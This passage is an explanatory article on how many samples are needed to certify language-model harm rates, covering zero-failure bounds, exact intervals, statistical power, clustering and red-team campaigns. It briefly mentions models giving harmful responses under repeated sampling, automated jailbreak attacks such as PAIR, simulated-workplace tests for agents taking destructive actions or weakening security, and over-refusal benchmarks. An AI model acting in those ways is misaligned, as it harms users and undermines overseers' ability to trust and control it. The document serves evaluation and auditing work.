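# How many samples it takes to certify a model's behavior: distribution testing and AI audits

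## What does it mean to test a model's behavior from samples?

Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science and statistics, studies how many random draws from an unknown probability distribution are enough to decide whether the distribution has some property or is far from having it. This matters for audits of language models because a model, in ordinary use, draws its response to a prompt from a probability distribution. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The model can therefore refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. An auditor who uses a company's interface usually sees the responses but not the probabilities, and has to judge the whole distribution from a limited number of draws.

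A few samples can be badly misleading about a model's behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and had an automated judge score the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always took its most probable token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For many requests the chance of harm was small but not zero, and one response per request was too few to detect it reliably.

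### The model as a distribution

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a formal setup that fits most audits. The auditor chooses a distribution π over prompts and draws a prompt x from it. The model then draws a response y from P(y | x), its distribution over responses to that prompt. The pair (x, y) is one sample, and its probability is π(x)P(y | x). P(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of each token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

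The probabilities of all prompt-response pairs would fully describe how the model behaves on those prompts at those settings, but there are too many pairs to list. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each prompt has about 10^1277 possible responses of 250 tokens.

The prompt distribution is part of what the auditor measures, which is easy to forget when the prompts are simply a list in a file. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. (Whether either resembles the prompts that people send after deployment is a further question.)

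Often a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, then reads the response and labels it harmful or harmless. This reduces the enormous set of outcomes to two, like the flip of a biased coin. The probability that the coin lands on "harmful" is the harm rate.

### Audit questions as properties

In distribution testing, a property is the set of all distributions that have it. "Harm is rare" is the set of distributions whose harm rate is at most some limit, say 1%. "This is the same model as the reference" is a set containing only the reference model's distribution over prompt-response pairs. Checking this second property is called identity testing if the auditor knows every probability in the reference distribution. If the auditor can only draw samples from the reference too, it is called closeness testing, which statisticians call two-sample testing.

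Testing calibration requires a different kind of sample, a pair (v, y) for each question, where v is the model's stated confidence that its answer is right and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) define a distribution over such pairs as calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a fraction t of the answers with stated confidence t are right. This is a weak demand in one respect, because a model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, whatever the question, would satisfy it.

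### How far apart two distributions are

"Far from having the property" needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is total variation distance. For two distributions p and q it is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

d(p, q) = max over events S of [p(S) − q(S)] = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes i. Suppose one model refuses a request with probability 0.5, answers it partly with probability 0.3 and complies with probability 0.2, while a second model has probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1.

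This distance measures how well a single response can distinguish the two models. Suppose a referee picks one of them by a fair coin toss, shows one response, and asks which model produced it. The best strategy is to name the second model if the response complies and the first otherwise, which is right with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55. In general, the best strategy is right with probability ½ + ½d(p, q). In the survey *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, Canonne (2024) proves the equivalent result that, for any test that sees one sample, the probability of mistaking p for q and the probability of mistaking q for p add up to at least 1 − d(p, q), with equality for the best test.

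Processing the samples cannot increase the distance. If two models are within 0.01 of each other in total variation, their harm rates differ by at most one percentage point under any grader. But two models with equal harm rates can share no responses at all, for example because one writes in English and the other in French, and their distance is then 1, the maximum. Total variation does not account for meaning, so a harmless paraphrase counts as much as a change of advice. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) lists this as one of two obstacles to comparing output distributions directly, along with the distributions' size.

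### Testers, and why they need a gap

A tester is a procedure that takes n independent samples from an unknown distribution and either accepts or rejects. It must accept with probability at least 1 − δ if the distribution has the property being tested, and reject with probability at least 1 − δ if the distribution is more than ε away from every distribution with that property. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which some tester meets both requirements for every possible distribution. It depends on ε, δ and the number of possible outcomes, k.

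If a distribution lacks the property but lies within ε of having it, any answer from the tester counts as valid, as Canonne (2020) notes in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*. The harm rate shows why a tester needs this allowance. If the true rate is r, the fraction of harmful responses among n draws fluctuates around r with standard deviation √(r(1 − r)/n). To tell two rates apart, the auditor needs that fluctuation to be well below the difference between them, so the number of responses needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. By the usual normal approximation, separating a rate of 1% from 2% with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 1,550 responses. Separating 1% from 1.1% takes about 112,000. Separating 1% from 1.0001% takes about 107 billion, or more than three years of sampling at 1,000 responses a second.

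With no gap between the models that should pass and those that should fail, the task is impossible. Drawing n samples instead of one multiplies the total variation distance between two candidates by at most n. For any n, a model's harm rate could exceed 1% by only 1/(10n). When a test tries to distinguish that model from one at exactly 1%, its two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which is hardly better than ignoring the data. Hu and colleagues report the same kind of barrier for calibration, measuring miscalibration by roughly how far the stated confidences would have to move. They find that no method can detect miscalibration smaller than order 1/√n from n samples.

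So someone has to choose ε by judging how large a departure would matter, because it can't be calculated from statistics alone. In practice, people often skip this step. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run with less compute, is equivalent to its original, and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

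### Testing, estimating and learning

A verdict is the least informative result an auditor can ask for. Estimation gives the value of some feature of the distribution, such as the harm rate, to within ±ε. Learning gives an approximation of the entire distribution that is within ε of the truth in total variation. For k outcomes, learning takes on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε² samples.

An auditor can test for a property by first learning the distribution to within ε/2. The auditor then computes, without further samples, whether the result lies within ε/2 of some distribution with the property. Testing therefore needs at most about as many samples as learning, and most of the field's work concerns how many fewer are enough. Sometimes the reduction is large. Testing whether a distribution is uniform, meaning that all k outcomes are equally likely, takes on the order of √k/ε² samples. With a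 million outcomes and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 samples, compared with 100 million for learning.

How much this helps an auditor depends on what counts as an outcome. A harmful-or-harmless label has k = 2, and the harm rate describes the whole distribution, so learning the distribution means estimating that rate. For whole responses, k is so large that even its square root, about 10^638 in the Llama-3 example, is far more samples than anyone could draw. That requirement is for the worst case, and Gao and colleagues expect real output distributions to be much simpler, since a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each position. An auditor who relies on this is making an assumption about the model, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

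### Lowering the error by repetition

Theorists often fix the error probability δ at 1/3, which seems too high for a safety audit, but repeating the test can make it much lower. An auditor can run the tester m times, with fresh samples each time, and take the majority verdict. Since each run is right with probability at least 2/3, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−m/18). Setting m to 18 ln(1/δ), rounded up, therefore brings the error probability to at most δ. The number of runs grows only with log(1/δ), so reducing the error probability from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of runs, from 83 to 249.

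Repeating a test sometimes takes more samples than necessary. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2019) showed that identity testing needs on the order of (√(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. When k is large, extra confidence therefore multiplies the number of samples by roughly √(log(1/δ)), rather than the log(1/δ) that majority voting requires. Neither method helps against a fault that all the runs share, such as a grader that misses a certain kind of harm in all 249 runs.

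### Passing a bad model, failing a good one

An audit can fail a model that has the property or pass one that is far from having it. These are called Type I and Type II errors, respectively, when the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) is that the model has the property. A tester keeps the probability of each below δ. Conventional significance testing fixes only the Type I error rate, usually at 5%. It sets no minimum for power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size and depends on the sample size. When the null hypothesis is "nothing is wrong with this model", the 5% limit protects the developer against a false alarm, but users depend on the power, which the procedure doesn't require anyone to calculate.

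Both guarantees describe the audit procedure and don't give the probability that a particular model it passed or failed is good. Suppose that one in every 100 models that developers submit is bad and δ is 5%. For every 100 submitted, the audit fails 4.95 good models and 0.95 bad ones on average, so about five in six of the models that fail are good. Among those that pass, only about one in 1,900 is bad.

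The same asymmetry explains why "no significant difference found" does not certify that two models are the same. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, points out that a p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two things. In Singh's example, two compressed versions of the same language model answered the same 1,000 mathematics questions, and their accuracies differed by 0.58 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34 points. It includes zero, so a conventional test finds no significant difference, but it also includes a gap of more than two points. Singh calculates that an evaluation meant to show that the two agree to within two points would have needed 2,730 questions,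 even if their true accuracies were identical. Similar accuracy also does not show that the two versions behave the same way. On 17.66% of the questions one was right and the other wrong, but these disagreements nearly cancelled out in the total.

An equivalence test solves this problem by reversing the burden of proof. The auditor sets a margin in advance and takes as the null hypothesis that the difference is at least that large. The data support a claim of equivalence only if they reject this hypothesis in both directions. Similarly, a tester would probably reject a distribution that is ε-far from the property, so acceptance is evidence that the distribution is not that far away, but not that the distance is zero.

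### Where the field comes from

Most of these ideas are older than computer science. Karl Pearson introduced the chi-squared test in 1900, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out the classical theory of the two errors in 1933. Much of the statistics that followed describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. Computer scientists came to the subject through property testing, the study of algorithms that inspect a small part of a huge object and decide whether it has a property or is far from having it.

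In 2000, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron checked whether a random walk on a graph had spread out evenly by counting how often two samples coincided. In the same year, five researchers studied distribution testing for its own sake. The full version of their paper, *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010), gives a way to compare two unknown distributions with a number of samples that grows roughly as k^(2/3). The obvious method, learning both distributions and comparing the results, needs at least on the order of k samples. Researchers have only recently applied distribution testing to language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, proposes an identity test that uses only sampled text to decide whether a far simpler machine with finitely many states describes a model's output closely enough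 to replace the model in a formal proof.

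## How many clean responses show that harm is rare?

If an auditor draws n responses from a model and the grader labels none of them harmful, the auditor can establish only an upper limit on the harm rate, and that limit depends on n. If the responses are independent and the grader makes no mistakes, a model with harm rate p produces n harmless responses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, a model with a harm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing 100 harmless responses in a row.

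### The zero-failure bound

To certify that the harm rate is below p, the auditor makes n large enough that a model exactly at the limit would rarely produce a clean sheet:

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

A model over the limit is even less likely to produce only clean responses than a model exactly at the limit, so δ caps the probability of passing any model that should fail. With δ at 5%, certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 clean responses, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. Lowering δ increases the requirement much less than lowering the limit does. Going from a δ of 5% to 1% raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 299 to 459.

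An auditor who already has n clean responses can solve the same inequality for p. The upper bound on the harm rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), which for large n is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is 2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it for medical readers in 1983. The rule slightly overstates the bound when n is small. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests how often an evaluation procedure reports a signal where none exists, found no false reports in 20 cases. It treats the exact upper limit of 13.9%, rather than the count of zero, as the result. The rule of three would give 15%.

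The usual margin of error around an observed rate r, 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n), fails here because it is zero when r is zero. Other fields have faced the same problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1997 warning in emergency medicine against using normal approximations for events that are rare or have not yet occurred. It also cites work in reliability engineering, where the obvious estimate for a failure nobody has seen is zero, which is of little use to anyone trying to avoid risk.

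### When some responses are harmful

The exact method for a sample with failures is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If x of n responses are harmful, the upper bound is the rate p at which a count of x or fewer would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to x.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses are harmful. When x = 0, the sum is just (1 − p)^n, which gives the bound above. A two-sided interval allows δ/2 for each end. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases. The observed rate is 3.61%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%.

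The method is exact in the sense that its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Because counts are whole numbers, the coverage is usually somewhat above 95% and the interval somewhat wider than necessary.

### What published results support

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports how the model responded to 300 election-related prompts that broke Anthropic's usage policy. Through the developer interface, with no standing instructions from Anthropic, 99.67% of the responses were harmless, which corresponds to one failure in 300. On claude.ai, the consumer product, where Anthropic's instructions come before the user's message, there were no failures.

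For the developer interface, the card gives a margin of ±0.66 points. Taken literally, this puts the harm rate between −0.33% and 0.99%. The exact two-sided interval is 0.01% to 1.84%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.57%. The card gives no margin for the clean result on claude.ai, but the exact one-sided bound is 0.99%. So 300 responses are just enough to certify a limit of 1%, provided none of them is harmful.

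These bounds treat the 300 prompts as independent draws from a larger supply of similar election prompts, and they don't apply to other requests. On a broader set of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, 5.33% of the same model's responses through the developer interface were graded as harmful. Anthropic describes this grading as deliberately conservative.

Testing many areas separately also raises the number of samples each area needs. Suppose an auditor tests 16 areas with 299 responses each, and the true harm rate is 1% in every one. Each area has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 56%. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor can divide δ by 16, which raises the requirement to 574 clean responses per area.

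A measured harm rate of zero puts no upper bound on the true rate unless the number of trials is also known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several rates of 0.0% for misbehavior in simulated workplaces, including destructive actions and weakening security, but does not give the number of trials. Zero in 300 trials would support a limit of 1%, and zero in 3,000 would support a limit of 0.1%. In discussing a different test, the same document warns that seeing no attacks does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Developers seem to omit trial counts routinely. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), in a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

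### Why a better analysis would not help

No analysis of plain samples (ordinary model responses with the grader's labels) can certify a limit of p on the rate of harm with far fewer than 1/p responses. The proof uses two coins. Coin A never lands on "harmful", and coin B does with probability p. A valid tester must accept A with probability at least 1 − δ and B with probability at most δ.

Coin A always produces n clean results, so the tester must accept a clean record with probability at least 1 − δ. Coin B produces exactly the same record with probability (1 − p)^n. When it does, the tester has the same data in front of it and accepts with the same probability. It therefore accepts B with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − p)^n, and this has to be no more than δ. Rearranging gives

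n ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)),

which is roughly ln(1/δ)/p when both p and δ are small. For a limit of 1% and δ of 5%, the minimum is 293 responses. The simple zero-failure test needs 299, so there is almost nothing left to gain.

The number of samples needed grows as 1/p here, not as the inverse square of the gap, because coin A has no random variation to obscure the difference. Coin A never gives a harmful result, so a single one rules it out.

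*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the same argument for learning agents that must keep a cost below a limit. If every observed cost is the same acceptable number, the measured variance is zero, and a confidence bound based only on the variance would have no margin. But a distribution whose average cost is over the limit can also produce those observations. The paper concludes that a valid bound needs a positive margin even when the data show no variation.

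The proof covers only plain samples, not importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where harm is common and then reweights the results.

### The cost to good models

Coin A is also unrealistic. A model that is safe enough to release will usually have some small harm rate, so it will often fail a test that allows no harmful responses. For a 1% limit, the test uses 299 responses. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, a model needs a rate of about 0.017%, which is 58 times lower than the limit.

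Real models can have violation rates close to a plausible limit. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs on representative traffic would not violate the company's harassment policy, which implies a violation rate of 0.0466%. A model with exactly that rate would be below half of a 0.1% limit, but would still fail a 2,995-response test for that limit about three times in four.

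The auditor can fix this by drawing more responses and allowing some failures. Showing that the harm rate is below 1% takes 299 responses if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, and 628 if two are. For a test to have a 95% chance of passing a model with a 0.5% harm rate and a 95% chance of failing one with a 1% rate, the auditor needs about 3,140 responses and can allow up to 22 harmful ones.

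| True harm rate | Chance of passing with 0 harmful in 299 | Chance of passing with at most 22 harmful in 3,140 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The two tests protect users equally well against a model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time. The larger test costs ten times as much, and nearly all of its added benefit goes to developers whose models are good but not perfect. A regulator who requires only the smaller test lets developers decide whether the larger, fairer one is worth paying for.

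To separate a rate p from a slightly higher rate (1 + γ)p, the auditor again needs the gap, γp, to be some multiple C of the random fluctuation in the observed rate, which is about √(p/n) when p is small:

γp ≥ C√(p/n), which gives n ≥ C²/(γ²p).

With a 5% chance of error each way and a small γ, C is about 3.3, and n is about 11/(γ²p). Telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 112,000 responses, so telling 0.1% from 0.11%, the same relative gap at a tenth of the rate, takes about 1.13 million. A better analysis would not reduce the order of growth here either, because the best possible test of one rate against another, for independent responses, sets a threshold on the number of harmful responses, and this calculation already describes that test.

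### Comparing two models

Developers often make a different claim, that a new model is safer than the old one. The auditor then has two unknown rates, and both samples fluctuate. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the number of responses needed from each model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 responses per model, or 7,358 in all. A two-sided test, which would also detect a rise, takes 4,670 per model. By a similar approximation, testing a single model whose rate is 0.5% against a fixed limit of 1%, with the same error rate and power, takes about 1,990. Comparing a model with its predecessor therefore takes nearly four times as many responses as testing it against a fixed limit.

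Existing test suites are much smaller than this. Kaur simulated the comparison at the sizes of eight widely used suites, with 8,000 repetitions for each setting. The power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). For two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), it was 22.6% and 18.7%. An evaluation the size of AdvBench would therefore miss this fall more than three times in four. Half of the suites had adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

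The same weakness hides deterioration from one model to the next. In Anthropic's election test, Mythos 5.1 gave one harmful response through the developer interface and its predecessor, Mythos 5, gave none. If the earlier model has no failures in 300 responses, the later one needs at least five for an exact one-sided test at 5% to find a significant difference. Its true harm rate would have to be about 2.2% to give an 80% chance of five or more failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes its election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra likewise calls a decline on hateful image inputs not statistically significant. These descriptions are reassuring only if the tests had enough power to detect a decline that would matter.

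In *PresenceBench*, models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases when told which policy to follow, and 1 in 72 in the plain set-up. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +15.7, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.116. The paper reports the difference as a hypothesis for later work, which seems right, because the data are about as consistent with a serious increase in safety failures as with no increase.

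### How much one clean sheet should change an opinion

Error probabilities describe how a procedure behaves over many uses. Kaur calculates something closer to what a decision-maker wants, which is how far one clean sheet should move an opinion about the model at hand. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the "elevated risk" hypothesis the harm rate is p, and under the "acceptable risk" hypothesis it is rp, where r is less than 1. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, since safety reports often claim a reduction of about half. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet is the probability of getting one under elevated risk divided by the probability under acceptable risk:

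Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

The odds of elevated risk after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. With 520 clean responses and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073, so someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of elevated risk at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. The evidence is weak in that case because 520 clean responses are fairly likely under both hypotheses.

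Kaur's rule is to release a model when Λ₀ is at most 1/(LO), where O is the prior odds of elevated risk and releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the clean responses must cut the odds of elevated risk a hundredfold. This takes 915 responses when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur also tabulates the probability of "false certification", the chance that a model with true harm rate p produces only clean responses in n samples. This is again (1 − p)^n.

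| True harm rate | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has close to the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A suite large enough to certify one model at 1% can still be too small to show that the model improved on its predecessor.

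### When one failure tells more than a clean sheet

For one harmful response in n, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1).

The factor 1/r counts against the model because a harmful response is more likely under the higher rate, while the remaining factor counts in its favor because the other n − 1 responses were harmless. Kaur measures the strength of each result by the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and finds that no failures and a single failure are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)). For 520 responses and r = 0.5, this rate is 0.133%. At lower rates the single failure is stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.7 at 0.1% and almost 26 at 0.01%.

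Above the crossing rate of 0.133%, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure, but over most of that range both results favor the model. At an elevated rate of 1%, Kaur reports that a clean sheet carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. Elevated risk predicts about five failures in 520 responses and acceptable risk predicts between two and three, so a single failure fits the safer hypothesis better. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favor the model once the elevated rate passes twice the crossing rate, or 0.267%. A clean sheet outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

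All of this concerns how often a model causes harm. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one failure that the auditor can reproduce is nearly conclusive, but finding no failures in any feasible number of samples is very little evidence that it can't.

### How much depends on the two hypotheses

The likelihood ratios depend heavily on r, which cannot be estimated from the data. Suppose the elevated rate is 1%. Halving the odds of elevated risk then takes 138 clean responses if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 77 if it is 0.1%, and 687 if it is 0.9%. If the acceptable rate is zero, Λ₀ is (1 − p)^n, and 299 clean responses cut the odds by a factor of 20. With an acceptable rate of 0.5%, even cutting them by a factor of 10 takes 458. The crossing rate for 520 responses also depends on r. It is 0.25% when r is 0.1 and 0.10% when r is 0.9.

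Fixing r at 0.5 also means that the "acceptable" rate rises and falls with the "elevated" one. When the elevated rate is 1%, a harm rate of 0.5% counts as acceptable, but when the elevated rate is 0.1%, a harm rate of 0.1% is already too high. This suits a claim that a new model has halved the harm rate of the old one. It is less suited to a regulator who wants to know whether a model's harm rate is below a set limit. The Clopper-Pearson bound is a better summary for that purpose because it needs no second hypothesis.

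Two point hypotheses also leave out every other harm rate the model might have. A Bayesian auditor could spread the prior over all of them. If the auditor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then sees 299 clean responses, the probability that the rate is above 1% falls to 4.9%. This is close to the 5% in the zero-failure test, but it describes this model's harm rate and depends on the prior.

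Kaur states most of the assumptions behind the audit of the eight suites. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, guided by published estimates. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures the kind of harm rate used in the calculation. The percentages are best read as what a sample of a given size could show. The formulas also treat prompts as independent, but prompts written from shared templates, or by an attacker who adapts from one attempt to the next, would provide fewer independent trials than the raw count.

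Kaur's strongest claim is that below a certain rate of harm, no feasible test of this kind is informative. With a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials and r at 0.5, a test with no harmful responses cannot even halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. The mathematics is sound, but the ceiling is a judgment about budgets and may be too low for automated testing. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests, more than three million for a single model, although responses to the same request are not independent trials. Raising the ceiling tenfold lowers the threshold rate tenfold. Kaur does not say that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the threshold, since nobody has good estimates of those rates. For any harm that does, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test suite and say what other evidence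 they are relying on.

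## What counts as one sample, and what if the grader makes mistakes?

The zero-failure bound holds only if the responses are independent and the grader labels every one correctly. But an auditor might collect 1,000 responses by sending each of 40 prompts 25 times. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, because a prompt that gets past a model's safety training once is likely to do so again. The 1,000 labels then provide much less information than 1,000 independent trials would.

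### The design effect

The standard correction comes from survey research, where interviewers often question several people in the same household or district. Suppose the responses come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two responses in the same cluster. If the responses were independent, the variance of the observed harm rate would be p(1 − p)/n. Clustering multiplies this by the design effect,

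1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each label now varies together with the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, an example from Kaur, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 1,000 responses are worth about 294 independent ones.

Correlations in real evaluations can be higher than that. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, measured a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt, so its 8,830 responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name individual people in their answers, had a correlation of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, making its 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. A cluster can also include several prompts, such as those written from the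 same template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test whose 9,622 questions share 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were equivalent to only about 1,030 independent ones.

Drawing more responses to the same prompts helps only up to a point. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, so 40 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 can never provide more information than 400 independent responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the randomness in how a model answers a given question from the randomness in which questions the evaluator picked. Repeated answers average out only the first. An auditor who has a fixed number of responses and wants an overall rate should therefore spread them over as many different prompts as possible.

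The design effect describes variance, so it is only a rough guide to how many responses are needed when all of them are clean. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 independent clean responses, and multiplying by the design effect of 3.4 gives 1,017. The exact number depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. If the prompts' harm rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for this kind of variation, 625 clean responses are enough. If some prompts carry no risk and the others all carry the same risk, it takes 850. When every response is clean, an auditor cannot tell which pattern applies, or even estimate ρ, because the labels are all identical. The value of ρ has to come from earlier tests or a cautious assumption.

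Standard software doesn't solve this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates error bars by resampling whole clusters instead of single responses. This is the right method for most evaluations, but if none of the responses is harmful, none of the resamples contains a harmful response either, and the error bar has zero width. The calculated errors also tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites as a usual minimum.

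Comparisons between models are an exception. If two models answer the same prompts, a prompt that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other, and its effect partly cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, comparing them prompt by prompt halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends comparing models this way wherever possible. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

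### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

A harm rate can be measured per prompt or per response, and published figures do not always make clear which. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, for an observed per-response rate between 0.24% and 1.22%.

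The harm rate per response predicts how often harm will occur in ordinary use. Someone seeking a harmful answer can ask again, so the relevant figure for that threat is the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in a given number of attempts. This share rises with the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports both the average share of responses that were harmful and the share of requests with at least one harmful response in three, using 50 harmful requests. In one example, the first figure was 35.3%. The second would also be 35.3% if the three responses to each request were always all harmful or all harmless. It would be 72.9% if every request carried the same risk and the responses were independent. The standard error in that example, 7.4 percentage points, measures variation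 between three runs on the same 50 requests, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

Sampling a prompt repeatedly is worthwhile when the auditor wants to know about particular prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that relying on a single response puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and it recommends at least three responses per prompt. If the auditor instead wants the overall rate per response, one response to each prompt gives an unbiased estimate, and a new prompt adds more information than a second response to an old one.

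### A red-team campaign is one trial

Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, rarely work from a fixed list. An expert may send 100 probes, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. The same applies to automated attacks. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* ran PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, once on each of its 50 requests. It reports how many requests succeeded, with no standard error for repeated searches.

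One campaign can still be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign produces harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if the model is acceptably safe. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

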